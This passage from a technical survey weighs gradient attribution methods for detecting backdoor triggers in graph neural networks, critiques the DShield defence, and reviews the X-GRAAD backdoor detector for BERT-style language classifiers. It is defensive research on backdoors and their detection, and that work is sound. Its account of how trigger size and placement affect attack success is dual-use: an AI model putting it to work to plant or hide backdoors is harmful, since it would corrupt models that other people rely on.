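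| Integrated gradients of the loss | −0.014 | 0.028 | −0.707 | −0.693 |

Integrated gradients help less if the defender uses the margin, because the margin does not saturate in this way. In Kipf and Welling's network, they may not help at all. If every paper's row grows from zero in proportion, the input to each hidden unit does too, so no ReLU switches on or off along the line. The gradient of a logit is then the same at every point on the line, and integrated gradients equal gradient times input. The two methods give different scores if the software adds biases to the hidden units, or if only one paper's row changes while its neighbours stay fixed.

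*GRAFT* (Sahoo and Mishra, 2026) changes only one node's row. It ranks the attributes that a network uses for each class, and it compares rankings by giving the network only the 20 highest-ranked attributes. For a graph convolutional network on Cora, accuracy was 0.775 with integrated gradients and 0.756 with gradient times input. The gap was much wider, at 0.718 against 0.405, for a graph isomorphism network, which adds up neighbours' rows instead of averaging them. Integrated gradients did at least as well in all twelve combinations of network and graph, though each comparison used a single training run.

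An all-zero baseline does not reveal every trigger. In the earlier example of a suppressed hidden unit, a paper's genuine words add 2 to the unit's input and the trigger adds −3. As the whole row grows from zero, the input is always negative, so the gate stays closed and the trigger scores zero again. A better baseline here is the same row without the suspected words. The unit's input then starts at 2 and reaches 0 two thirds of the way along the line, so the trigger scores $-3\cdot 2/3=-2$, which matches the amount of evidence it suppressed. However, the defender must already suspect certain words to use this baseline.

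*Xplain* (Kumari, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2024) describes another weakness of gradient methods, in this case on backdoored image models. In its example, a trigger in one corner of the image changes the prediction from "tree" to "forest", but the same trigger has no effect in a different corner. *Xplain* reports that integrated gradients and three of its variants still marked the moved trigger as important. A word always occupies the same column, so an attacker can't move it within a row. But the same word may change the prediction for one paper and not for another whose neighbours outweigh it, so a high score alone does not prove that an attribute decided the class.

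### Averaging over noisy copies

Gradients can also vary sharply between inputs that are almost identical. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, changed an image by an amount too small for a person to see. The network still classified it correctly, but the gradient for a single pixel changed considerably along the way. Their remedy is to average the gradient over $n$ copies of the input with random noise added:

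$$\hat g_j(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\partial S(x+\varepsilon_i)}{\partial x_j},\qquad \varepsilon_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" reports that noise of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the clearest maps, and that using more than 50 noisy copies of an image made little visible difference. The maps were judged by eye because there were no correct answers to compare them with. A clearer map is weak evidence that the scores are right, and this visual check can't be used on scores for a list of words.

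Noise of this kind also turns a paper's row of zeros and ones into a row that no paper could have. With a standard deviation of 0.15, it changes each of the 1,433 entries in a Cora row by a small positive or negative amount. The noise vector has a typical length of $0.15\sqrt{1433}\approx 5.7$, which is greater than the length of a row with 18 ones, $\sqrt{18}\approx 4.2$. A defender who wants to smooth the scores could instead delete a few random words from each copy, which leaves a row that a paper could have.

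*BayesGrad* (2018) gives a formula for SmoothGrad on graph convolutional networks. The formula takes the length of each gradient vector before averaging, which merges the attributes in that vector into one positive number. A defender looking for individual words should average the signed gradients instead.

### Guided backpropagation

*Striving for Simplicity*, a 2014 paper on image networks, introduced guided backpropagation. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reports cleaner images than an earlier method gave, again with visual clarity as the standard. The method changes how the gradient passes back through a ReLU: besides the usual gate, it sets every negative value to zero. For the two-layer network the score becomes

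$$\sum_k \hat A_{vk}\hat A_{ku}\sum_m \mathbf 1[p_{km}>0]\;W^{(0)}_{jm}\max\big(W^{(1)}_{mc},0\big).$$

Guided backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only in the maximum at the end, which removes every hidden unit that counts against class $c$. Suppose a word raises two active hidden units by 1 each, and their weights for "Theory" are 2 and −2. The word has no effect on the logit and its gradient is zero, but guided backpropagation gives it a score of 2. This makes harmless words look like support for the target class, and the scores no longer add up to the prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues also point out that the method still gives zero wherever a ReLU is off, so it does not solve saturation either.

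### Grad-CAM on graphs

Grad-CAM measures importance inside the network instead of at its input. In 2019 Pope, Kolouri and colleagues, in *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, adapted it to networks that classify whole graphs, such as molecules. Let $F_{kn}$ be the value of hidden feature $k$ at node $n$, let $y^c$ be the logit of class $c$, and let $N$ be the number of nodes. The method first computes a weight for each hidden feature and then a score for each node:

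$$\alpha_k^c=\frac1N\sum_n\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial F_{kn}},\qquad L^c[n]=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^c F_{kn}\Big).$$

By this stage message passing has already mixed each node's attributes with those of its neighbours, and the formula adds up all the hidden features. Grad-CAM can therefore highlight a paper but can't identify the trigger words in it. Although Yu and colleagues cite Grad-CAM, their printed formula is a plain input gradient, so evidence about Grad-CAM has little bearing on DShield's scores.

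Pope and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with the plain gradient on two sets of graphs describing photographs and three sets of molecules. They hid every node with a score above 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the drop in accuracy. On a set of molecules labelled for toxicity, accuracy fell by 0.53 with the plain gradient and by 0.11 with Grad-CAM.

The plain gradient looks more faithful on this test, but it highlighted more than 99% of the atoms on average, so the test hid almost the entire molecule. Under 1% of the atoms it highlighted differed between the two classes, whereas Grad-CAM's choices hardly overlapped. This happened because Pope and colleagues set the gradient's negative entries to zero and took the length of the resulting vector, so a node with a positive gradient for even one attribute got a positive score. A fair comparison has to remove the same number of items for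 each method.

### Baselines for dense attributes

In Cora, an all-zero row represents a paper with no words. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with no signal and an output near zero, and the all-zero row meets both conditions in a network without constant terms. Attributes in other graphs are often dense embeddings, lists of numbers in which nearly every entry is nonzero and a zero doesn't mean that anything is absent. The 128 attributes of each paper in OGBN-arXiv are an example.

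Suppose attribute A is about 5 for every node in a graph, and attribute B is about 0.2. An attacker raises B to 1.2 on one node, where A happens to be 5.1, and the model's margin is linear in both:

| Attribute | Value | Usual value | Weight | Score with a zero baseline | Score with the usual value as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.1 | 5.0 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1 |
| B (altered) | 1.2 | 0.2 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

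A zero baseline ranks the harmless attribute A first because it gives A credit for a value that every node shares. Using each attribute's median as the baseline removes this credit, and a few poisoned nodes can't move a median far. But any attribute equal to its baseline scores zero, since the formula multiplies by $x_j-x'_j$. Kumari and colleagues describe the same problem in images, where a black baseline hides the importance of black pixels.

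Sundararajan and colleagues found an all-zero embedding to be a good baseline for text networks. They attribute this to training, which tends to give unimportant words small vectors. That explanation holds when the network learns the vectors itself, but the defender usually receives node attributes already computed, so it gives no reason to treat zero as neutral. Sahoo and Mishra also warn that integrated gradients with a zero baseline may do worse on dense attributes. Gaussian noise is more reasonable for dense attributes than for zeros and ones, provided its size matches the spread of each attribute.

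### Deleting the highest-scored attributes

Any of these scores may fail to match what the model uses. The most direct test of faithfulness is to delete the attributes with the highest scores and see how far the prediction falls. In the four-attribute example with a trigger weight of 3, deleting the trigger lowers paper $v$'s margin by 1.0, while deleting one of the paper's three words at random lowers it by 0.27 on average.

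Comparing scores with random deletion can be too easy a test when attributes are sparse. Of twenty attributes drawn at random from Cora's whole dictionary, an average of only 0.25 occur in a given paper. Deleting them usually changes nothing, so almost any score would beat random deletion. Drawing the random attributes from the words present in the paper makes the test harder.

Sahoo and Mishra ran the largest recent test of attribute scores on graph networks, with 13 graphs, four kinds of network and five training runs each. They computed integrated gradients for ten varied nodes per class, averaged the absolute scores and took the top 20 attributes. They then measured accuracy with only those attributes present, and how much accuracy fell when they were deleted. For five graphs they also tried random attributes and a frequency ranking, which lists the attributes with the highest average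 value in each class and does not use the model.

| Graph | Accuracy with only the top 20: gradients | Frequency | Random | Accuracy lost by deleting the top 20: gradients | Frequency | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.793 | 0.773 | 0.153 | 0.194 | 0.189 | 0.052 |
| PubMed | 0.806 | 0.683 | 0.344 | 0.164 | 0.160 | 0.065 |
| Coauthor-CS (researchers) | 0.903 | 0.924 | 0.068 | 0.168 | 0.206 | 0.057 |
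| Computers (products) | 0.541 | 0.459 | 0.124 | 0.306 | 0.284 | 0.048 |
| Squirrel (web pages) | 0.351 | 0.311 | 0.202 | 0.087 | 0.096 | 0.064 |

The gradient scores easily beat random selection on the first four graphs, but selecting words by frequency came close and was better on Coauthor-CS. A method can therefore pass a deletion test by finding words that are common in a class, without showing anything specific about the trained model. The table also covers whole classes, and a trigger on ten papers might barely change a class average, so a defender should repeat the test on individual nodes.

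Sundararajan and colleagues object that deletion can create inputs unlike anything the network saw in training, and the prediction may fall for that reason alone. The objection is weak when a test deletes a single word, since the paper is still plausible without it. It is stronger for tests that keep only 20 attributes, and for dense embeddings, where setting an entry to zero may produce an unusual value. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) scores nodes. It replaces the attributes of each node under test with values shuffled from elsewhere in the same graph and averages the result over ten shuffles, but still uses the results only to compare methods under the same conditions.

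Two other studies suggest that results from one model don't carry over to another. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) used gradients to score edges in a range of graph models, then removed the top 10%. Removing these edges consistently did more damage than removing random ones in only a few of the models. *Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models* (2026) tested attribute scores on hypergraphs, in which one edge can join many nodes. Its network, HGNAN, produces its own scores. With 20% of attributes altered, these scores beat random ones by a wide margin on all three datasets and clearly beat gradient times input on two. Such a network is easier to explain, but its scores don't describe the suspect model a defender may already have.

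The result of a deletion test also depends on how many items are deleted. In a separate test of neighbours on one hypergraph, removing the neighbour with the highest weight lowered the predicted probability 12.2 times as much as removing a random one. When ten neighbours were removed, the ratio was 3.0. A defender should plot the results for the full range of deletion counts instead of choosing one count.

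### Randomising the weights

A score computed from the data alone can pass the deletion test, as frequency does. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed a test that detects such scores by replacing the model's trained weights with random ones and computing the scores again. For a linear function $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1,w_2)$, so new weights give new scores. A frequency ranking would fail this test because it would stay the same.

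*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that scores changed when the model's weights were randomized for every method it tested that leaves the gradient unmodified. For integrated gradients on an image network, randomizing just the last layer brought the correlation between the old and new rankings close to zero. Guided backpropagation did badly in the original study because its maps did not depend on the model's parameters, according to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the images. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed. The stronger reason to avoid guided backpropagation on graphs is that it drops evidence against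 a class.

On Cora, gradient times input can seem to fail this test when it has not. About 1,415 of a paper's 1,433 scores are zero both before and after randomising the weights, because those words are absent from the paper, and these shared zeros make the two sets of scores look alike. The comparison should cover only the words present. A defender can apply the same test to DShield's masked rows. If the rows still group the same nodes after the weights are randomised, the groups come from shared words.

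### Planting a known trigger

A defender can also create a case with a known answer, as benchmarks of graph explanations have long done. *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling et al., 2020) and *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (Agarwal et al., 2023) used tasks with correct explanations known in advance.

Sahoo and Mishra tested their attribute scores by adding one artificial attribute to each node and training a new network. The attribute was equal to 1 for 95% of the nodes in a chosen class and for 5% of all others. In all 11 combinations of graph and network, their method ranked it among the top three attributes for the chosen class, and in nine it ranked first. The attribute often appeared in the lists for other classes too, including four of the other six on Cora. This may be partly because the method averages absolute scores, which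 ignores their sign.

This test is easier than finding a backdoor. Nearly the whole class had the planted attribute, so counting frequencies would also have found it, as Sahoo and Mishra acknowledge. By contrast, only 10 of 541 labelled papers carry the trigger in Yu and colleagues' attacks on Cora.

Xu, Abad and Picek (2023), in *Rethinking the Trigger-injecting Position in Graph Backdoor Attack*, ran a test closer to backdoor detection. They planted triggers covering 5% of the attributes in Cora and CiteSeer. For each triggered test node, they then used GNNExplainer, which learns a mask of important attributes by optimisation, to list as many attributes as the trigger covered. For most nodes, the list contained more than half of the trigger positions, compared with about 5% for a random list. This share was usually higher where the attack had succeeded.

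In one exception, the trigger occupied attributes that had already been important, and a graph convolutional network on Cora gave those positions high scores even on nodes where the attack had failed. Xu, Abad and Picek attribute this to the model still using those positions to recognise the original class. For a clear result, a defender should therefore plant the test trigger on attributes that mattered little before, and on about as many nodes as a real attacker would. As a control, the defender can give another unused attribute to random nodes, regardless of their labels, and check that its score stays low.

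### Small changes to the graph

Scores that pass these tests may still change when someone edits the graph slightly. In the two-layer network, if the links stay fixed, the gradient of a logit changes only when a ReLU gate opens or closes. Suppose a hidden unit at the paper with three neighbours has an input of 0.05, and someone adds a word to that paper with a weight of −0.3 for this unit. The paper's own row counts for 1/4, so the unit's input changes by −0.075 and the gate closes. If the input had been 0.2, the gate would have stayed open and the unit's contribution to every score would not have changed.

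This gives a simple guarantee. If an attacker changes at most $r$ words in paper $v$, the gradient of $v$'s logits stays the same as long as

$$\hat A_{kv}\sum_{j\in T_r(m)}|W^{(0)}_{jm}|<|p_{km}|$$

for every hidden unit $m$ at $v$ and at each of its neighbours $k$, where $T_r(m)$ is the set of $r$ words with the largest absolute weights for that unit. The condition is strict, and one unit close to zero is enough to break it, though the change may then be small. It covers edits to words only. A new citation changes $d_i$ and therefore the scale of the scores, even if every gate stays as it was. The guarantee also concerns stability alone, so a wrong score can meet it.

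Retraining the network can change the scores much more. When Sahoo and Mishra trained graph convolutional networks with different random starts and data splits, two runs typically shared about 19 of their top 20 attributes on Cora, but only about 8 on PubMed. Both lists may be correct, since two networks can learn to use different words. This variation is useful for detecting backdoors. An attacker who does not know the defender's model needs a trigger that works on many models, so the trigger should keep scoring highly while the other top attributes change. But stability alone is not evidence of faithfulness. On Squirrel, a graph isomorphism network gave the same top 20 attributes in every run, but its accuracy with only those attributes was 0.200, no better than guessing among five classes.

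### A choice for sparse and for dense attributes

For sparse binary attributes, the margin gradient multiplied by the attribute's value is the best starting point, because it takes little compute, keeps the sign and avoids the saturation of the loss. The defender can then check the scores by deleting words and rerunning the network. Only the words present in a paper need testing, about 18 per Cora paper, so checking all the labelled papers takes about 10,000 runs of a small network. Deleting the top-scored words together is also worthwhile, because a trigger with many words may still work after any one of them is removed.

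For dense attributes, integrated gradients of the margin are the better choice, with the median row as the baseline and about 50 steps. Dense attributes have no natural zero, so the gradient at the exact input is less meaningful and deletion has no obvious definition. To test the scores, a defender can replace the highest-scored entries with values from other nodes and compare the result with replacing the same number of entries at random. It also helps to repeat the calculation with a few real rows from other classes as baselines. If the ranking changes a lot between baselines, the scores of single attributes are too unreliable to examine one by one, and the defender should compare the whole pattern of scores between nodes.

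## Deciding whether a model relies too much on a few attributes

Every prediction has some highest-scored attribute, so a high score does not prove that a model has a backdoor. The defender has to summarize each node's scores in a few numbers that can be compared across nodes, then decide which values are unusual.

### Three measures of reliance

Let $s_{vj}$ be the score of attribute $j$ at node $v$, which is the gradient of the margin in favour of $v$'s label multiplied by the attribute's value. Let $s^+_{vj}$ be the same score with negative values set to zero, and let $T_k(v)$ be the $k$ attributes of $v$ with the highest positive scores. Concentration is the share of the positive score that these top attributes hold:

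$$C_k(v)=\frac{\sum_{j\in T_k(v)}s^+_{vj}}{\sum_j s^+_{vj}}.$$

In the four-attribute example, the poisoned paper $v$ has positive scores of 0.2 for "bound" and 1.0 for the trigger. The trigger therefore accounts for 1.0 of the total positive score of 1.2, or 83%.

Agreement is the overlap between the top attributes of two nodes with the same label:

$$A_k(u,v)=\frac{|T_k(u)\cap T_k(v)|}{k}.$$

The agreement is 1 if the two lists are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. If two papers both have the trigger as their top attribute, their agreement for $k=1$ is 1.

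The margin drop is the fall in the margin when the defender deletes the top attributes and runs the model again:

$$D_k(v)=M_v(x_v)-M_v\big(x_v\text{ without }T_k(v)\big).$$

For paper $v$ it is 1.0. The margin is more informative here than the predicted class. In a clean-label attack, removing the trigger from a poisoned paper lowers its margin but usually doesn't change its predicted class, because the paper's genuine words keep it in the target class.

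Any of these numbers can mislead when used alone. Suppose that $v$ and its two clean neighbours all cite each other and all have the label "Theory", so that the margin has the same gradient at each of them:

| Paper | Positive scores | Concentration, $k=1$ | Margin drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ (poisoned) | "bound" 0.2, trigger 1.0 | 83% | 1.0 |
| $u$ (clean) | "bound" 0.2, "proof" 0.1 | 67% | 0.2 |
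| $w$ (clean) | "proof" 0.1 | 100% | 0.1 |

Paper $w$ has the highest concentration because it has only one word in favour of its label. Dividing the top score by the average positive score corrects for this, giving 1.67 for $v$, 1.33 for $u$ and 1.0 for $w$.

A trigger with many attributes can instead make a poisoned node's scores less concentrated than a clean node's. Suppose a poisoned Cora paper has its usual 18 words plus 200 trigger words, all with the same score. Its top ten words hold under 5% of the total, while the top ten words of a clean paper with 18 equal scores hold 56%. A defender should therefore look for both unusually high and unusually low concentration. It also helps to count how many attributes make up 80% of the positive score, which here is 175 for the poisoned paper and 15 for the clean one.

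Averaging the agreement over a whole class can hide a backdoor too. If Cora's 541 labelled papers were split equally among its classes, each class would have about 77. Ten poisoned papers would form 45 of the 2,926 pairs in such a class, so if their agreement rose from 0.2 to 1, the class average would rise by only 0.012. The average agreement of each paper with its five most similar papers is a better measure, because each poisoned paper has nine other poisoned papers to match.

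### Why a high value needs a comparison

Clean models also rely on a few informative words. Many theory papers will have "bound" or "proof" among their top words because these words do indicate theory, and deleting them will lower the margin.

A high rank is weak evidence of a backdoor, because some genuine word ranks first even in a clean class, and the ranking looks much like that of a backdoored class. Sahoo and Mishra describe their test with a planted attribute as the first to detect an attribute shortcut in graph networks from class-wide scores, but they knew which attribute to look for.

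A study of images suggests that the comparison should be between models as well as between inputs. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs. In one version of the data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a faint watermark. In a second version, half of each had it, so it gave no information about the class. In a third version, no image had it. The network trained on the first version learned to use the watermark. Its score on a standard measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer matched the class.

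Clark and colleagues then measured how much importance five attribution methods, including integrated gradients, assigned to the watermarked area. Adding a watermark to the test image sharply raised that area's importance for all three networks, even the one that had never seen a watermark in training. The watermark's presence explained over 45% of the variation in importance, and whether watermarks had matched the class in training explained at most 3%. An edge-detection filter, which uses no trained network, produced similar importance maps.

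This result may not fully apply to node attributes. Clark and colleagues used absolute values, which discard the sign, and a word in Cora has no edges or brightness to make it stand out. Every word present has the value 1. Dense attributes are closer to the image case. If an attacker raises an attribute to five times its usual value, gradient times input multiplies its score by five in any model with the same gradient, including a clean one. A high score at the altered node would then partly reflect the unusual value rather than what the model learned in training.

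The ideal comparison is the same node in a clean model, but the defender in Yu and colleagues' setting has no trusted data to train one. One substitute is to compare each node with others that have the same label. If $m_v$ is the value of a measure at node $v$, the defender can compute

$$z_v=\frac{m_v-\mathrm{median}(m)}{\mathrm{median}\big(|m-\mathrm{median}(m)|\big)},$$

where the medians cover all nodes with that label. Poisoned nodes with extreme values will then stand out.

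The threshold matters because poisoned nodes are rare. If a defender sets it at a value that 5% of clean nodes exceed, about 27 of the 531 clean labelled papers in Cora will be flagged. Even if the defender also catches all ten poisoned papers, nearly three quarters of the flagged papers will be clean. Requiring both a large margin drop and high agreement with other flagged papers should remove many of these, since the words that most affect classification vary more from paper to paper than a shared trigger does.

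A defender can also train comparison models on small random samples of the labeled papers. A one-tenth sample contains one poisoned paper on average, and about 35% of such samples contain none. A genuine topic word should keep much of its score in these models, while a trigger's score should fall. However, a tenth of Cora's labels is only about eight papers per class, so the scores will be noisy, and rare but genuine words may lose their scores too.

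### The evidence behind DShield

Yu and colleagues based the attribute part of DShield on a study of the two clean-label attacks, GCBA and PerCBA. They poisoned ten Cora papers with a trigger size of 200 attributes and trained a two-layer graph convolutional network on the poisoned graph. They then computed the attribute mask of every labelled paper and multiplied it by the paper's attributes. They displayed the masked rows with t-SNE, which turns long rows of numbers into points on a plane and keeps similar rows close together.

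In the pictures for both attacks, the poisoned papers clustered together. Yu and colleagues also plotted distances computed from the masked rows and found that poisoned papers were far from normal ones. They took this as evidence of attribute over-emphasis.

These plots provide information about only one of the three measures above, agreement. They can't show concentration or margin drop because the masks ignore the size of each score. A t-SNE plot also shows similarity only roughly, because the sizes of its clusters and the gaps between them have little meaning.

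The clustering might also come from altered attributes that the poisoned papers share, rather than from the model. Plotting the attributes without a mask, and again with masks from a clean model, would help to settle this.

The separation was also less robust than it looks in the distance plots. Yu and colleagues computed those distances after shortening the masked rows with UMAP, another method designed to keep similar rows together. Without this step, GCBA's success rate on Cora was 74.54%, compared with 1.11% against the full defence. The differences between the unshortened rows were apparently too weak for DShield to use.

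The attack success rates, which were above 80% for both attacks, are better evidence of reliance because they measure changes in the model's own output. They show that the model depended heavily on the trigger, but not that this dependence was visible in the attribute scores of the ten training papers.

Two hundred attributes are also more than "a few". They make up 14% of Cora's dictionary, about eleven times as many words as an average paper contains. In later tests Yu and colleagues varied the number from 100 to 350, so even their smallest trigger was more than three times the size of SPEAR's 29 words. Their results therefore support searching for unusual patterns across many attributes, but they don't show how well DShield would find a trigger of five or ten words.

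### Triggers that the model ignores

Other clean-label experiments found the opposite of over-emphasis. Zhang, Ma and Dai took three attacks that normally relabel the poisoned nodes, GTA, UGBA and DPGBA, and ran them without changing any labels. They added ERBA, a clean-label attack that attaches small random graphs. For each poisoned node in Cora, they counted how many of the most important nodes belonged to the trigger:

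| Attack, with clean labels | Trigger's share of the top 3 nodes | Share of the top 5 nodes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERBA | 12.3% | 15.1% | 18.22% |
| GTA | 21.0% | 22.6% | 32.45% |
| DPGBA | 33.8% | 34.7% | 59.55% |
| UGBA | 42.4% | 44.3% | 68.32% |

The model mostly used the poisoned node's genuine neighbours, which already explained its label. Poisoning more nodes made little difference. On PubMed, going from 100 to 300 poisoned nodes raised ERBA's success rate from 22.2% to 23.0% and UGBA's from 71.1% to 71.5%.

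The four attacks rank in the same order by trigger importance as by success rate. Four is a small sample, but the pattern fits the results for GCBA and PerCBA. A backdoor works only if the model relies on the trigger, so accurate importance scores should show some sign of a successful attack. A failed attack leaves little to detect because the model has learned little from it. Zhang and colleagues also designed an attack to make the trigger more important to the model, and its success rate on Cora was 98.52%.

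They give a theorem for the link as well. Let $\gamma$ be the trigger's share of the $n_i$ most important neighbours of node $i$, and suppose it is below one half. If the attributes are independent of each other, the probability that the model assigns the node to the target class $t$ is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{n_i\,(\tfrac12-\gamma)^2\,\|W\mu_t-W\mu_i\|^2}{2\,d\,S^2\,\|W\|^2}\right).$$

Here $W$ is the model's weight matrix, $\mu_t$ and $\mu_i$ are the average attribute rows of the target class and the node's own class, $d$ is the number of attributes, and $S$ is the largest absolute value of any attribute. The limit falls as $\gamma$ drops further below one half.

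The limit is too loose to be useful on a graph like Cora, where $d$ is 1,433 and $S$ is 1. With 18 words per paper, the squared distance between two class averages can't be much more than 36. For ERBA, with $n_i=3$ and $\gamma=0.123$, the formula allows a success rate of over 99%, but the measured rate was 18%. The evidence for the link therefore comes from the experiments.

The experiments also show that a trigger can work without dominating the prediction. UGBA succeeded on 68% of nodes although its trigger made up less than half of the top three attributes, so a defender who only looks for triggers that hold most of the score could miss it. Discouraging over-reliance during training may not be enough either. Zhang and colleagues tried four defences of this kind against their own attack on OGBN-arXiv, and its success rate stayed above 80% each time.

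These importance scores are for added nodes, so the percentages in the table have no direct counterpart for GCBA and PerCBA. The reasoning should still apply, because an altered attribute also has to compete with genuine words that explain the label. In Yu and colleagues' tests, PerCBA reached only 7.05% on Flickr without any defence. The model had hardly learned the trigger, so low attribute scores there would be weak evidence about the quality of the scores.

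### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A trigger is a kind of shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no connection to the task. The defender usually doesn't know what the shortcut looks like. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help when the shortcut is unknown. They trained image networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a signal such as a hospital tag to the images of one class.

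To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the tag to images from other classes and counted how many moved to the tagged class. This is the same calculation as an attack success rate. They kept networks with a rate above 85% as shortcut models and those below 10% as normal models. They then compared explanation maps with a similarity index on which 1 means identical and two random images score close to 0. For the tag on hand X-rays, the results were:

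| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model's map of a tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model's map of a tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut model against normal model, on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

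The maps highlighted the tag both for the shortcut model, which used it, and for a normal model, which ignored it, so someone looking at a single map could easily raise a false alarm. Clark and colleagues' later watermark results agree. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps gave no reliable sign of the shortcut on untagged images. None of the methods reliably detected a subtler signal, a blurred background.

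They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use. Participants who saw SmoothGrad maps of a shortcut model gave it a median rating of 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible shortcuts. The median was 4 without any explanation, so the maps made people somewhat more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the model.

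Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps contain more information than people can see. They first showed in a simplified test that the similarity index could not identify a useless explanation, since maps of pure noise scored above 0.96 on all three of the 2022 comparisons.

They then replaced the human viewer with a trained classifier. For each kind of shortcut, they trained 100 image models that used it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models in each group and tested it on explanations from the other 30. With integrated gradients, it was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of simple shapes and 99% to 100% on another, compared with 50% for guessing. On the second set, it was almost as accurate when the explanations were for images that did not contain the shortcut and came from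 unaffected classes.

This weakens the claim that explanations miss unknown shortcuts, but it does not give the defender a ready detector. The classifier had been trained on examples from 70 models with the same kind of shortcut, so the shortcut was not unknown in the way a backdoor would be. A defender could plant many different triggers in copies of a graph and train a classifier on the resulting attribute scores, since small graph networks take little compute to train. Cardozo and colleagues' experiment does not show whether such a classifier would detect a trigger unlike any of the planted ones. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, notes that shortcuts, especially complex ones, are still hard to find with standard explanation software, and describes methods that help human experts look for them.

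The graph defender has one advantage over the people in Adebayo and colleagues' study, because the defender has the training graph. The poisoned nodes are therefore among the nodes to score, even though nobody has marked them. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing explanations on inputs that contain the suspected signal and for the class it points to. Scoring every labelled node for its own label does both automatically. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) also used training data, tracing predictions back to specific regions of specific training images. This exposed shortcuts based on small patches that ordinary attribution methods had missed.

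Once some attributes look suspicious, the defender can copy the test that Adebayo and colleagues used to confirm a shortcut. The defender adds the attributes to papers from other classes and counts how many the model then assigns to the suspected target class. Genuine words that strongly indicate that class may also move some papers, so the defender should repeat the test with the same number of top-scored words from ordinary papers in the class. A trigger should move many more papers than these words do.

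### A detector for language classifiers

Measures of this kind have worked well on text. *Unmasking Backdoors* (Das, Chen and Bhuyan, 2025) describes X-GRAAD, which checks each text that a language classifier receives. For each token (a word or word fragment), it computes the length of the gradient of the predicted class's logit and divides it by the average over the text. This is the concentration measure corrected for the number of tokens, except that it ignores the sign. X-GRAAD multiplies the result by a second score, which measures how much more attention than average the token receives from the rest of the text. The text's anomaly score is the highest of these products.

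The defender sets the threshold with clean texts, normally at the value that 5% of them exceed. When a text exceeds the threshold, X-GRAAD changes a character or two in the most suspicious word and runs the classifier again. False alarms do little harm, because a small misspelling rarely changes the prediction for a clean text. But a defender who removes flagged nodes from a training graph loses real data with each false alarm, and so needs a higher threshold.

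Das and colleagues tested three attacks on three sets of texts. With the language model BERT, the attacks' success rate fell to zero in all nine combinations, and accuracy on clean texts stayed between 91% and 95%. In a clean-label test on film reviews, the success rate fell from 100% to 1.2%. Other models gave less consistent results. With DeBERTa, between 2% and 49% of attacks still succeeded. For ALBERT, whose scores varied less, Das and colleagues had to lower the threshold so far that they flagged 35% of clean texts.

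The defender had easier conditions than on Cora. The attackers poisoned 10% to 50% of the training texts, compared with under 2% of Cora's labelled papers, and the defender had clean texts for setting the threshold. The triggers were usually single rare words such as "cf". A graph convolutional network also has no attention weights, so only the gradient half of the score is available. In Das and colleagues' tests, the combined score left fewer successful attacks than either half alone.

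When Das and colleagues used triggers of several words, such as "a crimson echo", BERT came to depend mainly on one word, "crimson", which made the trigger easy to find. This may not carry over to graphs. In Kipf and Welling's network, training changes an attribute's first-layer weights according to the papers in which it occurs. If two trigger words occur in exactly the same papers, their weights change identically at every step, so neither word can come to dominate. A trigger of 200 such words would keep its influence spread almost evenly among them, and the defender would have to delete a large part of the trigger before the margin fell noticeably.

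## Finding the poisoned nodes and the target class

DShield uses attribute scores to compare nodes that have the same label. In each class, it separates a majority of similar nodes from a minority that differs. It treats the class whose minority differs most as the target class, and that minority as the poisoned nodes.

The method handles each class separately because the defender does not know the target class, and because comparing every labelled node with every other is impractical on a large graph. OGBN-arXiv has 29,091 labelled nodes, so a single matrix would hold about 846 million distances. If its 40 classes were equal in size, one matrix per class would reduce the total to about 21 million.

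For a Cora class with 77 labelled papers, the steps that use attribute scores are:

| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model on the suspect graph | All attributes, links and labels | A network that has learned the backdoor, if there is one |
| Differentiate each paper's loss | The network and the 77 papers | 77 rows of 1,433 gradients |
| Keep only the signs | The gradients | 77 attribute masks |
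| Multiply masks by attributes | The masks and the papers' words | 77 rows containing only the words that support the label |
| Shorten the rows with UMAP | The masked rows | 77 rows of a few numbers each |
| Compare the papers | The short rows | A 77 × 77 matrix of distances |

The published formula for the mask appears to keep the attributes that count against the label, so its sign needs checking before use. With a correct mask, the rows of poisoned papers should share trigger words but differ in their genuine words.

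### Why raw distances can mislead

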